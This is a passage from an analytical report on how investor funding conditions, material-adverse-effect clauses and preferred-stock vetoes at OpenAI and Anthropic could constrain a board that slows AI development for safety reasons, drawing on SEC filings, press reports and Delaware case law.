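OpenAI could have tried to replace the missing $20 billion, probably on worse terms. Suppose it had received $20 billion from SoftBank's round at the agreed price and then raised another $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $182 billion, 30 percent below $260 billion. The 30 percent discount is an assumption meant to reflect investors' disappointment at a failed restructuring. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI issued no other shares in the meantime and gave the new investors no special rights.

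- Condition met: 40 ÷ (260 + 40) = 13.3% of the company sold
- Condition missed, first $20 billion: 20 ÷ (260 + 20) = 7.1%
- Condition missed, replacement $20 billion: 20 ÷ (182 + 20) = 9.9%
- First group's stake after the replacement round: 7.1% × 182 ÷ 202 = 6.4%
- Total sold if the condition is missed: 6.4% + 9.9% = 16.3%

Existing owners would have given up three more percentage points of the company, worth about $9 billion at the original $300 billion valuation. The share price in this example falls by 35 percent, more than the valuation, because the $182 billion includes the $20 billion already raised. If the share price had fallen by 30 percent, OpenAI would have sold a total of 15.7 percent of the company. With a pre-money valuation of $130 billion, it would have sold 19.5 percent.

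A board that thought the restructuring was a serious mistake could have accepted the loss of three percentage points of equity, and OpenAI might even have lost nothing. In December, SoftBank valued its shares at 53 percent more than it had paid. At that valuation, OpenAI could have raised the second $20 billion by selling less stock, giving up 11.3 percent in total. However, SoftBank was valuing a company that had already restructured, so its figure is a poor guide to what investors would have paid for one that had tried to restructure and failed.

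OpenAI would not have faced an emergency in January 2026 if it had needed to look for other investors. According to the forecast it gave shareholders that summer, it would have had about $11.5 billion left at the end of December before any second closing. SoftBank's reduced payment would have raised that to $21.5 billion, compared with $41.5 billion if the planned closing had gone ahead in full. If OpenAI's spending had exceeded its income by $1 billion a month, the $21.5 billion would have lasted about 21 months.

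OpenAI's spending was about to grow far beyond that rate, though. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* cites an estimated $1 trillion in commitments to computing infrastructure, so OpenAI would soon have needed many other investors. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in May that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because of its governance. Obsolete, which obtained the letter, notes that Bloomberg had reported one of those rounds as oversubscribed. If the lawyers were right, failing to restructure would have cost OpenAI more than the $20 billion, because later investors would have faced the same caps.

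### Whether the deadline compromised the nonprofit

The nonprofit's directors had to decide how much stock to accept in exchange for the profits above the caps. If they held out for more past the deadline, the company they controlled could lose $20 billion in funding. Critics think no board could judge the public interest fairly in that position.

Their case rests largely on the resulting terms. Under the old operating agreement, OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the two. Obsolete treats this as the central change and suggests it is why investors who had set aggressive deadlines were comfortable with the new plan. Not for Private Gain had identified six safeguards in the old structure. It concluded that the May proposal would remove one, the profit caps, and put the other five at risk. Tyler Whitmer,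 a member of the group, called the power to replace directors "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before. Fortune (2025) asked in May whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's stake until its control meant little.

OpenAI responded that its mission required the money. Altman wrote that making its services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. He argued that profit caps had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. The nonprofit would also gain resources as the company grew, and OpenAI promised that independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake. SoftBank said it was investing because OpenAI needed massive computing power to reach artificial general intelligence and because SoftBank wanted a share of the resulting growth.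 It did not publicly explain why it had made half the money conditional.

The May reversal is the best evidence against the critics. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control while $20 billion was still outstanding and before SoftBank had publicly accepted the new structure. But either attorney general could have blocked the original plan, so dropping it may have been the surest way to restructure by December. The decision is therefore equally consistent with the board defending its mission and with it trying to restructure quickly.

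The fairness of the 26 percent stake is no easier to judge, because it depends on what the profits above the caps might have been worth, and that depends on how valuable advanced AI becomes. A negotiator with no deadline might have held out for more. SoftBank did not need to threaten anyone, since the directors knew the date and the amount, and there is no public sign that it did. Goto's remarks in May suggest the company was waiting to see what happened.

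The deadline also helped anyone whose approval OpenAI needed before December, because they could ask for something in return. Microsoft and the attorneys general both did, and some of what the attorneys general obtained concerned safety. A funding condition can therefore pressure a board without giving the investor control over the result.

### The condition and the pace of development

None of the announced terms concerned model releases, training runs or research spending, so this is not an example of an investor making payment depend on faster AI development. OpenAI's board could have halted a training run for safety reasons in the summer of 2025 and still met the condition as SoftBank described it, provided it completed the recapitalization by December. The case does show that money due on a fixed date can push a board to restructure its company.

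SoftBank's unpublished contract with OpenAI may have contained other conditions. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the chip designer Ampere, and SoftBank Group disclosed that one condition of that deal was that Ampere suffer no material adverse effect, the usual contract term for serious and lasting harm to a business. SoftBank did not mention such a condition in its notices about OpenAI. If the OpenAI contract included one, a long halt that destroyed much of OpenAI's revenue might have given SoftBank an argument for not paying.

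The deadline for the restructuring has passed, but the restructuring could still affect a future slowdown. OpenAI's directors no longer have to put the mission first. Its investors' returns are no longer capped, so they now stand to lose more from a slowdown if AI turns out to be enormously profitable.

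## Instalments tied to stock listings, revenue and computing capacity

SoftBank's 2025 condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, but in 2026 investors tied their instalments to commercial progress. Amazon promised OpenAI $35 billion if OpenAI reached an undisclosed milestone or prepared to list its shares. Google and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $50 billion between them, with Google's part linked to revenue and Amazon's to the delivery of computing capacity. None of the published conditions is about safety, but a board that slowed development could cause its company to miss several of them.

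### Amazon's option and its two triggers

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on February 27, describes two investments in OpenAI. Amazon would pay $15 billion on March 31 in OpenAI's funding round, and another $35 billion later under a separate letter agreement. The letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is Exhibit 10.1 to the filing. It is public, but Amazon redacted several of the most important definitions.

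Under the letter, an Amazon subsidiary committed to buy 50,895,254 shares of OpenAI's Series C preferred stock for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 a share, the same price as in the first payment. Amazon could buy some or all of the shares early, on six business days' notice. OpenAI could not refuse, and could delay the sale only for regulatory reasons, by up to 20 more business days.

Amazon therefore had an option as well as a duty to buy the remaining shares. It could buy at the old price even if OpenAI's value rose. If the value fell, Amazon could wait, and would have to pay only if one of two events occurred. Amazon was also partly protected against a fall in OpenAI's share price, because if OpenAI later sold stock cheaply enough to trigger an adjustment for existing Series C holders, the shares Amazon had not yet bought would receive the same adjustment.

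The first event that would require Amazon to buy all the remaining shares was a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose details Amazon redacted. OpenAI had two business days to report it, and Amazon then had five to pay.

The other trigger was a stock listing. OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI made its registration statement public, whichever came later. In its 8-K, Amazon described this trigger as OpenAI completing a listing, but under the letter's timetable the payment could fall due before trading began. Amazon might have had to pay even if OpenAI filed publicly and then called off the listing a few weeks later.

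The undisclosed milestone has attracted the most speculation. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), a post by a financial data company, repeats a Financial Times report that the milestone required OpenAI to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). GeekWire, a technology news site, notes that The Verge and others had guessed the same, and quotes Sam Altman telling CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

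Altman's remark does not quite contradict the press report, although GeekWire took it as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI. Altman ruled out deals that end at AGI, whereas the reported milestone would have required Amazon to pay once OpenAI reached AGI. If the report is right, OpenAI could have collected the money sooner by developing AGI faster, and might have lost it by taking until 2029. The milestone's definition is redacted, so the AGI condition is known only from the press report.

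### What else had to be true before Amazon paid

Even after a trigger, Amazon could refuse to pay unless OpenAI met these closing conditions:

- OpenAI's statements about itself in the main purchase agreement were still true. For most of them, an error counted only if it could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect.
- OpenAI had kept its promises in the letter, the purchase agreement and a separate "Investment Letter" in all material respects. Its chief executive or finance chief had to certify this and the accuracy of the statements.
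- Regulators had given the necessary approvals, and no law or court order prohibited the purchase.
- OpenAI had not signed an agreement to sell the company.
- OpenAI was not in bankruptcy or similar proceedings.
- OpenAI satisfied a redacted condition headed "Specified Event(s)".
- OpenAI satisfied two redacted conditions about its commercial agreements.
- OpenAI satisfied two further conditions found in the purchase agreement, which is not public.

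The letter also defines a "Specified Event Termination", so the Specified Event is something that can end. If the condition was unmet when payment fell due, Amazon could delay paying until five business days after OpenAI satisfied it. If a Specified Event began before a listing and was still under way 12 months after the listing, the whole commitment lapsed.

OpenAI also had to report an event within two business days of its senior managers becoming aware of it. That wording fits an outside event, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order, better than a decision by OpenAI's own board. This is only an inference, though, and the redacted definition could still cover something a cautious board might do, such as withdrawing a product for months.

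The commercial conditions may matter more to a board that wants to cut spending. The letter defines "Material Breach", but the definition is redacted and the term appears nowhere else in the visible text. It must therefore be used in a redacted passage, most likely the conditions on commercial agreements. In that case, Amazon could have withheld the investment if OpenAI seriously broke its cloud contract.

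Amazon said in its press release about the deal that OpenAI would expand an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power station.

The investment also depended on a second commercial contract, a joint collaboration agreement that the companies signed on the day of the letter to make services based on OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on AWS. If either side validly terminated that agreement, the unpaid part of the $35 billion commitment would end immediately. GeekWire points out that the agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know what would justify terminating it. A board that kept new models from Amazon for safety reasons might therefore have put the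 investment at risk, even though no disclosed condition mentions a release date.

### What OpenAI could do if Amazon refused

If Amazon had refused to pay without a valid reason, OpenAI could have asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the purchase, a remedy called specific performance. Courts usually prefer to award money, but Amazon and OpenAI agreed in advance not to argue that an order would be inappropriate. Amazon's parent company also guaranteed its subsidiary's payment.

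Except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, neither Amazon nor OpenAI could recover more than the unpaid part of Amazon's $35 billion commitment. If Amazon had paid $13.7 billion and stopped, the limit would have been $21.3 billion. OpenAI could not claim lost profits.

The right to specific performance would have been valuable to a board that had slowed development but still met the conditions. Without it, Amazon might have refused to buy the shares and paid little, because OpenAI's damages would have been close to zero if it had then sold them to someone else at the same price. A court order forcing Amazon to buy would have saved OpenAI from looking for another buyer at a bad time, although a lawsuit would still have taken months.

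The commitment was to expire on December 31, 2028, unless it ended earlier. A board that expected to slow down for a year could have planned around that date more easily than around a typical 12-month milestone.

### Why Amazon paid early

Amazon (2026) confirmed in its first-quarter report that it had paid the first $15 billion. The next quarterly report, filed on July 31, showed a further $13.7 billion paid between April and June and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Calcbench had pointed out in May that Amazon was obliged to pay only $15 billion unless OpenAI listed or reached the milestone, but Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, within about five months of signing.

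金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that neither trigger had occurred. It attributes the payment to a change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had considered legal action on the grounds that OpenAI's deal with Amazon might breach that contract. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated. The timing is consistent with Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), which reported on April 28 that Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products the day before.

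Amazon may also have wanted to secure the price, since it knew in July that the commitment and its fixed price would end if the collaboration agreement did. It did not yet know that OpenAI's autumn round would value the company at $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, the shares Amazon bought for $35 billion would be worth roughly $50 billion, assuming OpenAI issued few others in the meantime.

Amazon can no longer pressure OpenAI by withholding any of the $50 billion. Amazon expects OpenAI's use of Trainium to start increasing in 2027, so it gave up that power before OpenAI had to do much of its part of the chip deal. If OpenAI's board cuts development spending that year, Amazon will have to rely on its cloud contract.

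### Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones at Anthropic

Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Google would invest $10 billion immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and $30 billion more if Anthropic hit performance targets. These are revenue targets, and Anthropic redacted the figures in its October exhibits.

A safety delay can make a company miss a revenue target even if no one objects to its safety measures. Suppose a contract releases money if quarterly revenue reaches $29 billion within nine months, and the company starts at $17 billion, Anthropic's level in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue grows by 20 percent a quarter, it reaches $29.4 billion just in time. If a safety delay holds revenue at $17 billion for two quarters before that growth resumes, revenue is only $20.4 billion at the deadline,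 and the company reaches the target six months late. The contract's deadlines determine whether the company loses the money or receives it later, so an outsider would need to know them as well as the target.

Google could also invest without waiting for revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) describes a March agreement that let Google buy up to $10 billion of non-voting stock at the listing price, with any purchase reducing the linked funding. On November 10, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing recorded no such purchase. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing nine days later, although, like Amazon at OpenAI, it could have kept that money conditional.

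Missing the targets for Google's remaining $10 billion might benefit Anthropic's existing shareholders. If the contract set a price below the current share price, Anthropic could raise the same amount by selling the public fewer shares than Google would have received. This is hard to check because, according to Rijo, several conversion prices are redacted in the exhibits.

In April 2026, Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available. Anthropic could draw none of the additional money at first. According to Amazon's first-quarter report, amounts become available as Amazon delivers agreed computing capacity. Anthropic then chooses whether to take the cash and, now that it has listed, gives Amazon common stock in return. The arrangement expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

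Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic's May round, which reduced the facility to $15 billion, EconoTimes reported. As with AMD's milestones, halting a training run would not by itself delay the money, but asking Amazon to postpone deliveries would. Amazon could also delay the money by delivering late, but it would give up cloud revenue to pressure its own customer.

Google and Amazon have more money at stake in those cloud contracts than in their unpaid instalments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud companies provide that capacity. Google's last conditional $10 billion is about 8 percent of what Anthropic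 must pay Google.

### SoftBank's dates and Nvidia's gigawatts

SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to put $30 billion into the OpenAI round that Amazon joined in February 2026. SoftBank planned to pay in three instalments of $10 billion, in April, July and October. Instalments due on fixed dates are the easiest kind for a cautious board to accept, because the company has no target to miss. SoftBank could have withheld one only under any general closing conditions in its contract.

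Nvidia's $30 billion stock purchase in the February round replaced a larger plan that the two companies never carried out. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. A letter of intent usually does not oblige either side to complete the deal, and in November Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement.

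The plan would have given OpenAI a weaker financial incentive to keep building than one might expect from the $100 billion figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. If OpenAI's board had postponed one gigawatt, it would have delayed $10 billion of investment but also at least five times as much spending.

### Which slowdowns would delay or stop a payment

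The table applies these conditions to the four kinds of slowdown. It leaves out the redacted terms and treats payments already made as still due.

| Payment depends on | Delayed release | Halted training | Cut in spending | Stopping to help another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock listing (Amazon, OpenAI) | Later, if the company waits for better sales before listing | Little effect at first | Little effect | Listing unlikely; Amazon may refuse if OpenAI agrees to a sale |
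| Revenue (Google, Anthropic) | At risk straight away | At risk once customers leave older models | Little effect, unless the company can serve fewer customers | Probably lost |
| Delivery of capacity (Amazon, Anthropic) | No effect | No effect if deliveries continue | Later, if Anthropic postpones deliveries | Depends on who takes the capacity |
| Installation of chips (Nvidia's abandoned plan) | No effect | Later, if new data centres wait | Later | Probably lost |
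| Calendar dates (SoftBank) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Depends on general closing conditions |

A revenue target is the most dangerous of these conditions for a company that delays a release, because the company loses sales and investment at the same time while still paying its computing bills. Funding tied to computing capacity is less harmful because it usually falls when the company is also buying less computing.

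A listing depends mostly on whether investors want the shares. OpenAI delayed its listing, though there is no public sign that it did so for safety reasons. If Amazon had not paid early, the delay would also have postponed its $35 billion, at a time when OpenAI was finding other investors hard to persuade. A board that delayed a listing to avoid publishing a prospectus during a safety review could face the same problem.

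Amazon's letter was especially one-sided for a board that wanted to merge with a safer rival. Amazon could have refused to pay if there was a signed agreement to sell OpenAI. But it could also have waived that condition and bought its shares at the fixed price as late as two business days before the sale closed. Amazon could therefore have joined a sale at a high price and stayed out of one at a low price that OpenAI's board had accepted for safety reasons.

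### Whether a six-month halt is a material adverse effect

An investor can also argue that it no longer has to pay because a slowdown has severely damaged the company. In Amazon's letter, a material adverse effect was the test for which errors in OpenAI's statements about itself were serious enough to matter, rather than a separate condition. Purchase agreements often include a statement that nothing has seriously harmed the business since the latest accounts. If OpenAI had made that statement and had to repeat it at closing, a very damaging halt could have made it untrue. After a listing, Amazon could have relied only on errors in a few basic statements, and the test did not apply to those.

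The companies defined the term in their unpublished purchase agreement and chose Delaware law to govern it. The leading Delaware case is *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018). Fresenius, a German healthcare company, had agreed in 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's main products then lost sales to new competitors, and its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55 percent in 2017, with no sign of recovery. An investigation prompted by whistleblowers also found serious problems with the data Akorn used to show that its drugs met regulatory standards.

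Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that Fresenius could withdraw from its merger with Akorn. It was the first time a Delaware court had let a buyer abandon a merger because of a material adverse effect, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling. The buyer had to prove that the harm was large and would last, judged over a period "measured in years rather than months". Laster found that the collapse in Akorn's business met this test. He separately estimated that the regulatory problems had cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's value under the deal, and found this material too, though he did not make 20 percent a general threshold.

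In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the Court of Chancery ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP, even though IBP's latest quarterly earnings were 64 percent lower than a year before. The court thought a short-term fall in earnings should not release a long-term buyer from the deal. An investor who wanted to back out because an AI company had stopped training for six months would face the same difficulty.

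Fast growth would make the investor's case harder still, because courts usually compare a company's results with those of the same period a year earlier. Suppose a company's revenue doubles each year and has just reached 100 a quarter. If a halt freezes revenue at that level for six months, it ends up about 29 percent below the 141 it would otherwise have reached, but still about 41 percent above the 71 of a year earlier. Profits would look worse because computing costs would keep rising, but a loss lasting two quarters would still be much less severe than Akorn's decline.

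The investor's best argument would be that the company had permanently lost its customers. Six months is a long time in AI, and customers can switch quickly. Cloud marketplaces, which also sell rival developers' models, accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A halt would probably not qualify as a material adverse effect if it had a published end date and the company expected to release a competitive model afterwards. An open-ended halt might qualify, especially if large customers had already signed long contracts elsewhere.

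Akorn argued that Fresenius had known about some of the risks when it signed, but Laster held that the contract contained no exception for known risks. By the same reasoning, warning investors through a public commitment to pause dangerous work would not protect a company unless the definition of a material adverse effect excluded such pauses.

Most definitions of a material adverse effect exclude changes that affect a whole industry, unless they hurt the company disproportionately. Investors would therefore find it harder to claim one over a pause agreed among several developers, or required by law, than over a pause by a single company. This would help Anthropic if, as Mowshowitz expects, it slowed down only together with its rivals.

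An investor might do better to look for a broken promise than to argue about the size of the harm. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), the seller of 15 American hotels had promised to run them in the ordinary course of business, consistent with past practice, until the sale closed. When the pandemic came, the seller closed two of the hotels and sharply reduced services at the others without the buyer's consent. Laster found no material adverse effect, because the contract excluded calamities. But he let the buyer withdraw because the seller had broken its promise, even though the changes were a reasonable response to an emergency. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed, and noted that the seller could have asked for consent, which the buyer could not unreasonably withhold.

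Amazon's letter required OpenAI to keep its promises in the purchase agreement and the Investment Letter. If either document contained a promise to carry on business as usual, a six-month halt to training could have excused Amazon from paying without proof of lasting damage, because stopping training departs from past practice even when a board does it for safety reasons.

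## What preferred-stock vetoes usually cover and how courts read them

Preferred stock usually comes with a list of acts that the company cannot carry out without the approval of the stock's holders, so an investor that has paid every instalment, as Amazon has at OpenAI, may still be able to block decisions. American venture lawyers usually start from model documents drafted by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). The lists below come from its model charter of September 2023 and its model investors' rights agreement of April 2024. NVCA has since revised both in its current *Model Legal Documents*, and companies negotiate their own changes.

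### Decisions that need the preferred shareholders' vote

Under the model charter, a company needs the preferred shareholders' approval to:

- dissolve, merge or sell itself, which includes selling or exclusively licensing substantially all its assets
- amend its charter or bylaws (in a milder version, only if the change harms the rights of the preferred stock)
- issue new stock (in a milder version, only if it ranks equal to or above the existing preferred stock)
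- raise the number of shares it is allowed to issue
- pay dividends or buy back shares, with exceptions such as buying back a departing employee's shares at cost
- borrow more than an agreed amount
- set up a subsidiary that it does not wholly own, or sell a subsidiary's main assets
- change the number of directors

Most of the items on the list protect the preferred shareholders' priority for payment or stop the company from changing the terms on which they bought their shares. None covers research, products or safety. Some items are optional. For debt, for example, the parties can require approval from the investors' directors instead of a shareholder vote.

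### Decisions that need the approval of an investor's director

Preferred shareholders often elect one or more directors, called preferred directors. NVCA's (2024) model agreement has an optional list of decisions that need these directors' approval, and these decisions are much closer to daily management. They include hiring, dismissing or changing the pay of top executives, making material changes to the annual budget during the year, and taking on debt outside that budget. They also include selling or licensing important technology outside ordinary sales, and entering strategic partnerships above a negotiated value, with $1 million as the suggested figure.

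Older lists also included any change to the company's principal business, as in Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007). NVCA replaced that clause with the budget test because the clause was ambiguous and hard to administer. Some investors evidently still ask for it, since the law firm Nixon Peabody said in December 2025 that such a change typically requires director approval. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) no longer has the list in its old place among the company's promises.

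A director's veto is weaker than a shareholder's because directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, not just the investor who appointed them, while shareholders can generally vote in their own financial interest. A fund that wants to stop a budget cut purely to protect its returns is therefore safer voting its shares than having its director vote no.

The charter must also authorise the director's veto. Delaware law lets some directors have more voting power than others only if the charter provides for it, and a veto amounts to extra voting power. Many companies had put the veto only in a private agreement, so NVCA added wording to its model charter in February 2018 to authorise it, according to an article on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' work.

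### How few shares can block a decision

The power of a veto depends on whose approval the company needs. NVCA usually calls for approval by the holders of a majority, or another agreed percentage, of all the preferred stock counted together. *Venture Capital 2025* (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) describes deals in which a new funding round needs approval from a majority of each series separately. A series is the batch of preferred stock that a company sells in one round.

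Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, each with one vote. Founders and employees hold 800 common shares, and investors hold 200 preferred shares, of which 40 are Series C.

| Approval the company needs | Votes needed | Smallest holding that can block | Share of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all preferred stock | 101 of 200 | 100 | 10% |
| Majority of Series C | 21 of 40 | 20 | 2% |
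| Two-thirds of Series C | 27 of 40 | 14 | 1.4% |

An investor with 14 of a company's 1,000 shares would have almost no influence over an ordinary vote, but under the strictest rule it could block a merger that all the other shareholders wanted. One charter in CapEdge, a database of company filings, has a rule of this kind. It requires approval from two-thirds of the Series C stock as long as at least two million of those shares remain outstanding. A contract can also require the consent of a single named investor, however few shares that investor holds, unless the contract sets a minimum.

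Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* explains that the list of actions investors can veto is usually short in the earliest rounds and grows later, and that the more valuable series sometimes get separate control. A company that has raised many rounds may therefore need consent from several groups with different interests.

When all preferred shareholders vote together, a small investor, such as the holder of 20 Series C shares, cannot block anything alone. Holders of a majority of the preferred stock can approve a deal that hurts that investor.

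### Why silence in a clause favours the board

Two Delaware cases turned on whether a veto over harmful charter changes also covered a merger with the same effect.

In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a shell company it had created for the purpose. The merger would have turned its preferred stock into common stock and replaced its charter with one that gave the preferred shareholders no special rights. The existing charter required two-thirds of the preferred stock to approve any amendment that materially harmed their rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave the preferred shareholders a vote on the merger. Preferred shareholders had lost an earlier case about Warner Communications because their clause did not mention mergers.

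*Benchmark v. Vague* (2002) concerned a veto clause that did not mention changes made through a merger. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, held preferred stock in Juniper, a credit card company. The clause, as quoted in Business Law Today, required Benchmark's consent to anything that would "materially adversely change the rights, preferences and privileges" of its shares. Juniper needed money, and an investor offered $50 million for a new series of preferred stock. Juniper first considered amending its charter to create the series, but realised that Benchmark could veto the amendment. It merged with its own subsidiary instead, and the merger agreement replaced the charter.

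The Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal. The merger would harm Benchmark's rights, but the clause did not mention mergers. The court thought Benchmark's lawyers could have copied the Avatex wording if they had wanted the clause to cover mergers.

Courts read vetoes narrowly because vetoes are exceptions to the board's power to manage the company. Preferred shareholders have only the special rights that the charter clearly states. Investors can negotiate for more, and later buyers of the company's shares must be able to rely on the public text. Delaware's courts have been more generous to investors when a clause is hopelessly unclear and the investors had no part in drafting it, but that would rarely help a company like Google or SoftBank, which negotiates its own terms.

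NVCA's model charter now covers acts done "directly or indirectly" by amendment, merger and several other routes. Investors can still lose protections that look obvious if the charter has no specific clause for them. For example, NVCA notes that creating a new series that ranks above the existing preferred stock would generally not count as an amendment that harms the existing series, so the model has a separate clause on senior stock.

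A clause that protects the rights of preferred stock does not let investors block a board decision that only lowers the value of their shares. If halting training cut an AI company's share price in half, the preferred stock would keep the same votes, liquidation preference and conversion terms, so the clause would not let investors block the halt.

A court may let a company's action stand even after a clear breach. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company issued promissory notes without the consent its charter required. The Court of Chancery declined to cancel the notes because that might have made the company insolvent and money could compensate the investor. NVCA responded with optional wording that makes any unapproved act void from the start. Delaware courts have since refused to weigh the consequences of voiding an act when the parties had agreed to such wording.

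### Vetoes in private contracts

An investor can also ask for a veto in a private agreement. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery cast doubt on many of these agreements in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis*. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed a contract requiring its founder's approval for 18 categories of decision, covering nearly everything a board does.

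In Moelis, Vice Chancellor Laster struck down all 18 approval rights and some of the founder's rights over board composition. He first asked whether the contract governed the company's internal affairs or was an ordinary business deal. JD Supra's *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights* lists factors for deciding this, including whether the other parties were insiders or shareholders and whether the contract reflected a commercial exchange. If the contract governed internal affairs, he then asked whether it limited the directors' judgement in a very substantial way. The same vetoes could have been valid in the charter, and Pohl and Jwo (2024), in *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights after Moelis Decision*, advised investors to consider moving their vetoes into it.

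In April 2024, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) made several promises in its model agreement subject to directors' duties, to reduce the risk that a court would refuse to enforce those promises, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*.

Delaware's legislature then reversed the rule. A new section 122(18) of the corporation statute lets a company agree with current or future shareholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's approval. The company must receive something in return that its board considers sufficient. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain a term that would be unlawful in a charter. The changes took effect on August 1, 2024 and cover older contracts, but not lawsuits already pending (Zeberkiewicz, *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2024).

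In one of those lawsuits, *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery again ruled against private vetoes. The software company N-Able had signed an agreement with its private equity investors, and its charter referred to the agreement. Laster held that a company could not avoid the limits on private vetoes by mentioning the contract in its charter. The parties could have changed the contract among themselves, so the other shareholders would have lost their vote on what was in effect a charter amendment.

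In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the founder's vetoes were valid when the company agreed to them, a question that now matters little for contracts that section 122(18) covers.

An investor could put a veto over training runs or model releases in a private contract today, and a Delaware court would probably not strike it down merely for being outside the charter. The directors would still owe fiduciary duties when they agreed to the veto and when they decided whether to comply with it. Even under the Moelis ruling, suppliers could obtain similar power through a genuine cloud or chip contract, because the restriction would be part of a commercial exchange.

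### What the model lists mean for a slowdown

The model documents do not require investors' consent for any of the four kinds of slowdown, but each may involve another step for which they do.

Delaying a release is least likely to trigger a veto, though the board would need a preferred director's approval to substantially revise the annual budget to pay for more testing or reflect lost sales.

A halt to training is harder to assess under a veto over material budget changes. If the approved budget set aside $10 billion for a training run, formally moving that money to safety research would probably count as a material change. Simply not spending it might not, because the clause covers approving changes to the budget and does not require the company to spend every dollar in it. Delaware courts read vetoes narrowly, so the board would have the better argument.

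If an investor's agreement still has the older clause on changing the principal business, the length of a training halt would matter. A company that pauses training for six months while selling its existing models is in the same business, but one that permanently stops developing new models and becomes a safety consultancy has arguably changed its business. An indefinite halt is harder to classify, and NVCA wanted to remove this kind of ambiguity.

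The clause on executives could matter more than either. Suppose a board votes to halt training and the chief executive refuses to comply. Under the April 2024 list, the board would need the preferred director's approval to dismiss the chief executive. The investor could therefore keep the chief executive in office, even though it would have no veto over the halt itself.

A board can most easily cut development spending when it adopts its next annual budget. In one version of the model agreement, the whole board approves that budget by its ordinary vote. In another, the preferred directors must also agree, so investors could refuse a lower budget every year.

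Stopping in order to help another developer would trigger the most vetoes. A merger or an exclusive licence of the main assets would need a vote of the preferred shareholders. Sharing model weights under a non-exclusive licence might avoid that vote, but it would still need a preferred director's approval as a licence of important technology outside ordinary sales. A partnership would also need that director's approval if it involved contributing staff or computing capacity worth more than the agreed limit.

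### Why a veto over new funding can matter more than a veto over the halt

A board that is free to stop training may still be unable to pay for the pause. Suppose a company has $9 billion and, during a halt, spends $1.5 billion a month more than it earns, so it can last six months. The board thinks the safety work will take a year, so it needs another $9 billion. A new investor offers the money in return for preferred stock that ranks above all the existing shares.

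If the company needs approval from a majority of the 40 Series C shares, the investor that holds 20 of them can block it. It might offer to consent if the board restarts training in the fourth month. The investor has no contractual say over training, but it controls the money that would let the board wait.

The other ways to raise money all have limits. Common stock ranks below the preferred, so the company could issue it without consent under the milder version of the model charter. But the company can issue only as many shares as its charter authorises, and NVCA notes that many venture investors refuse to authorise a significant number of spare common shares. Borrowing may breach the debt limit. Convertible notes may also need consent, because one version of the clause on new stock covers promises to issue shares later.

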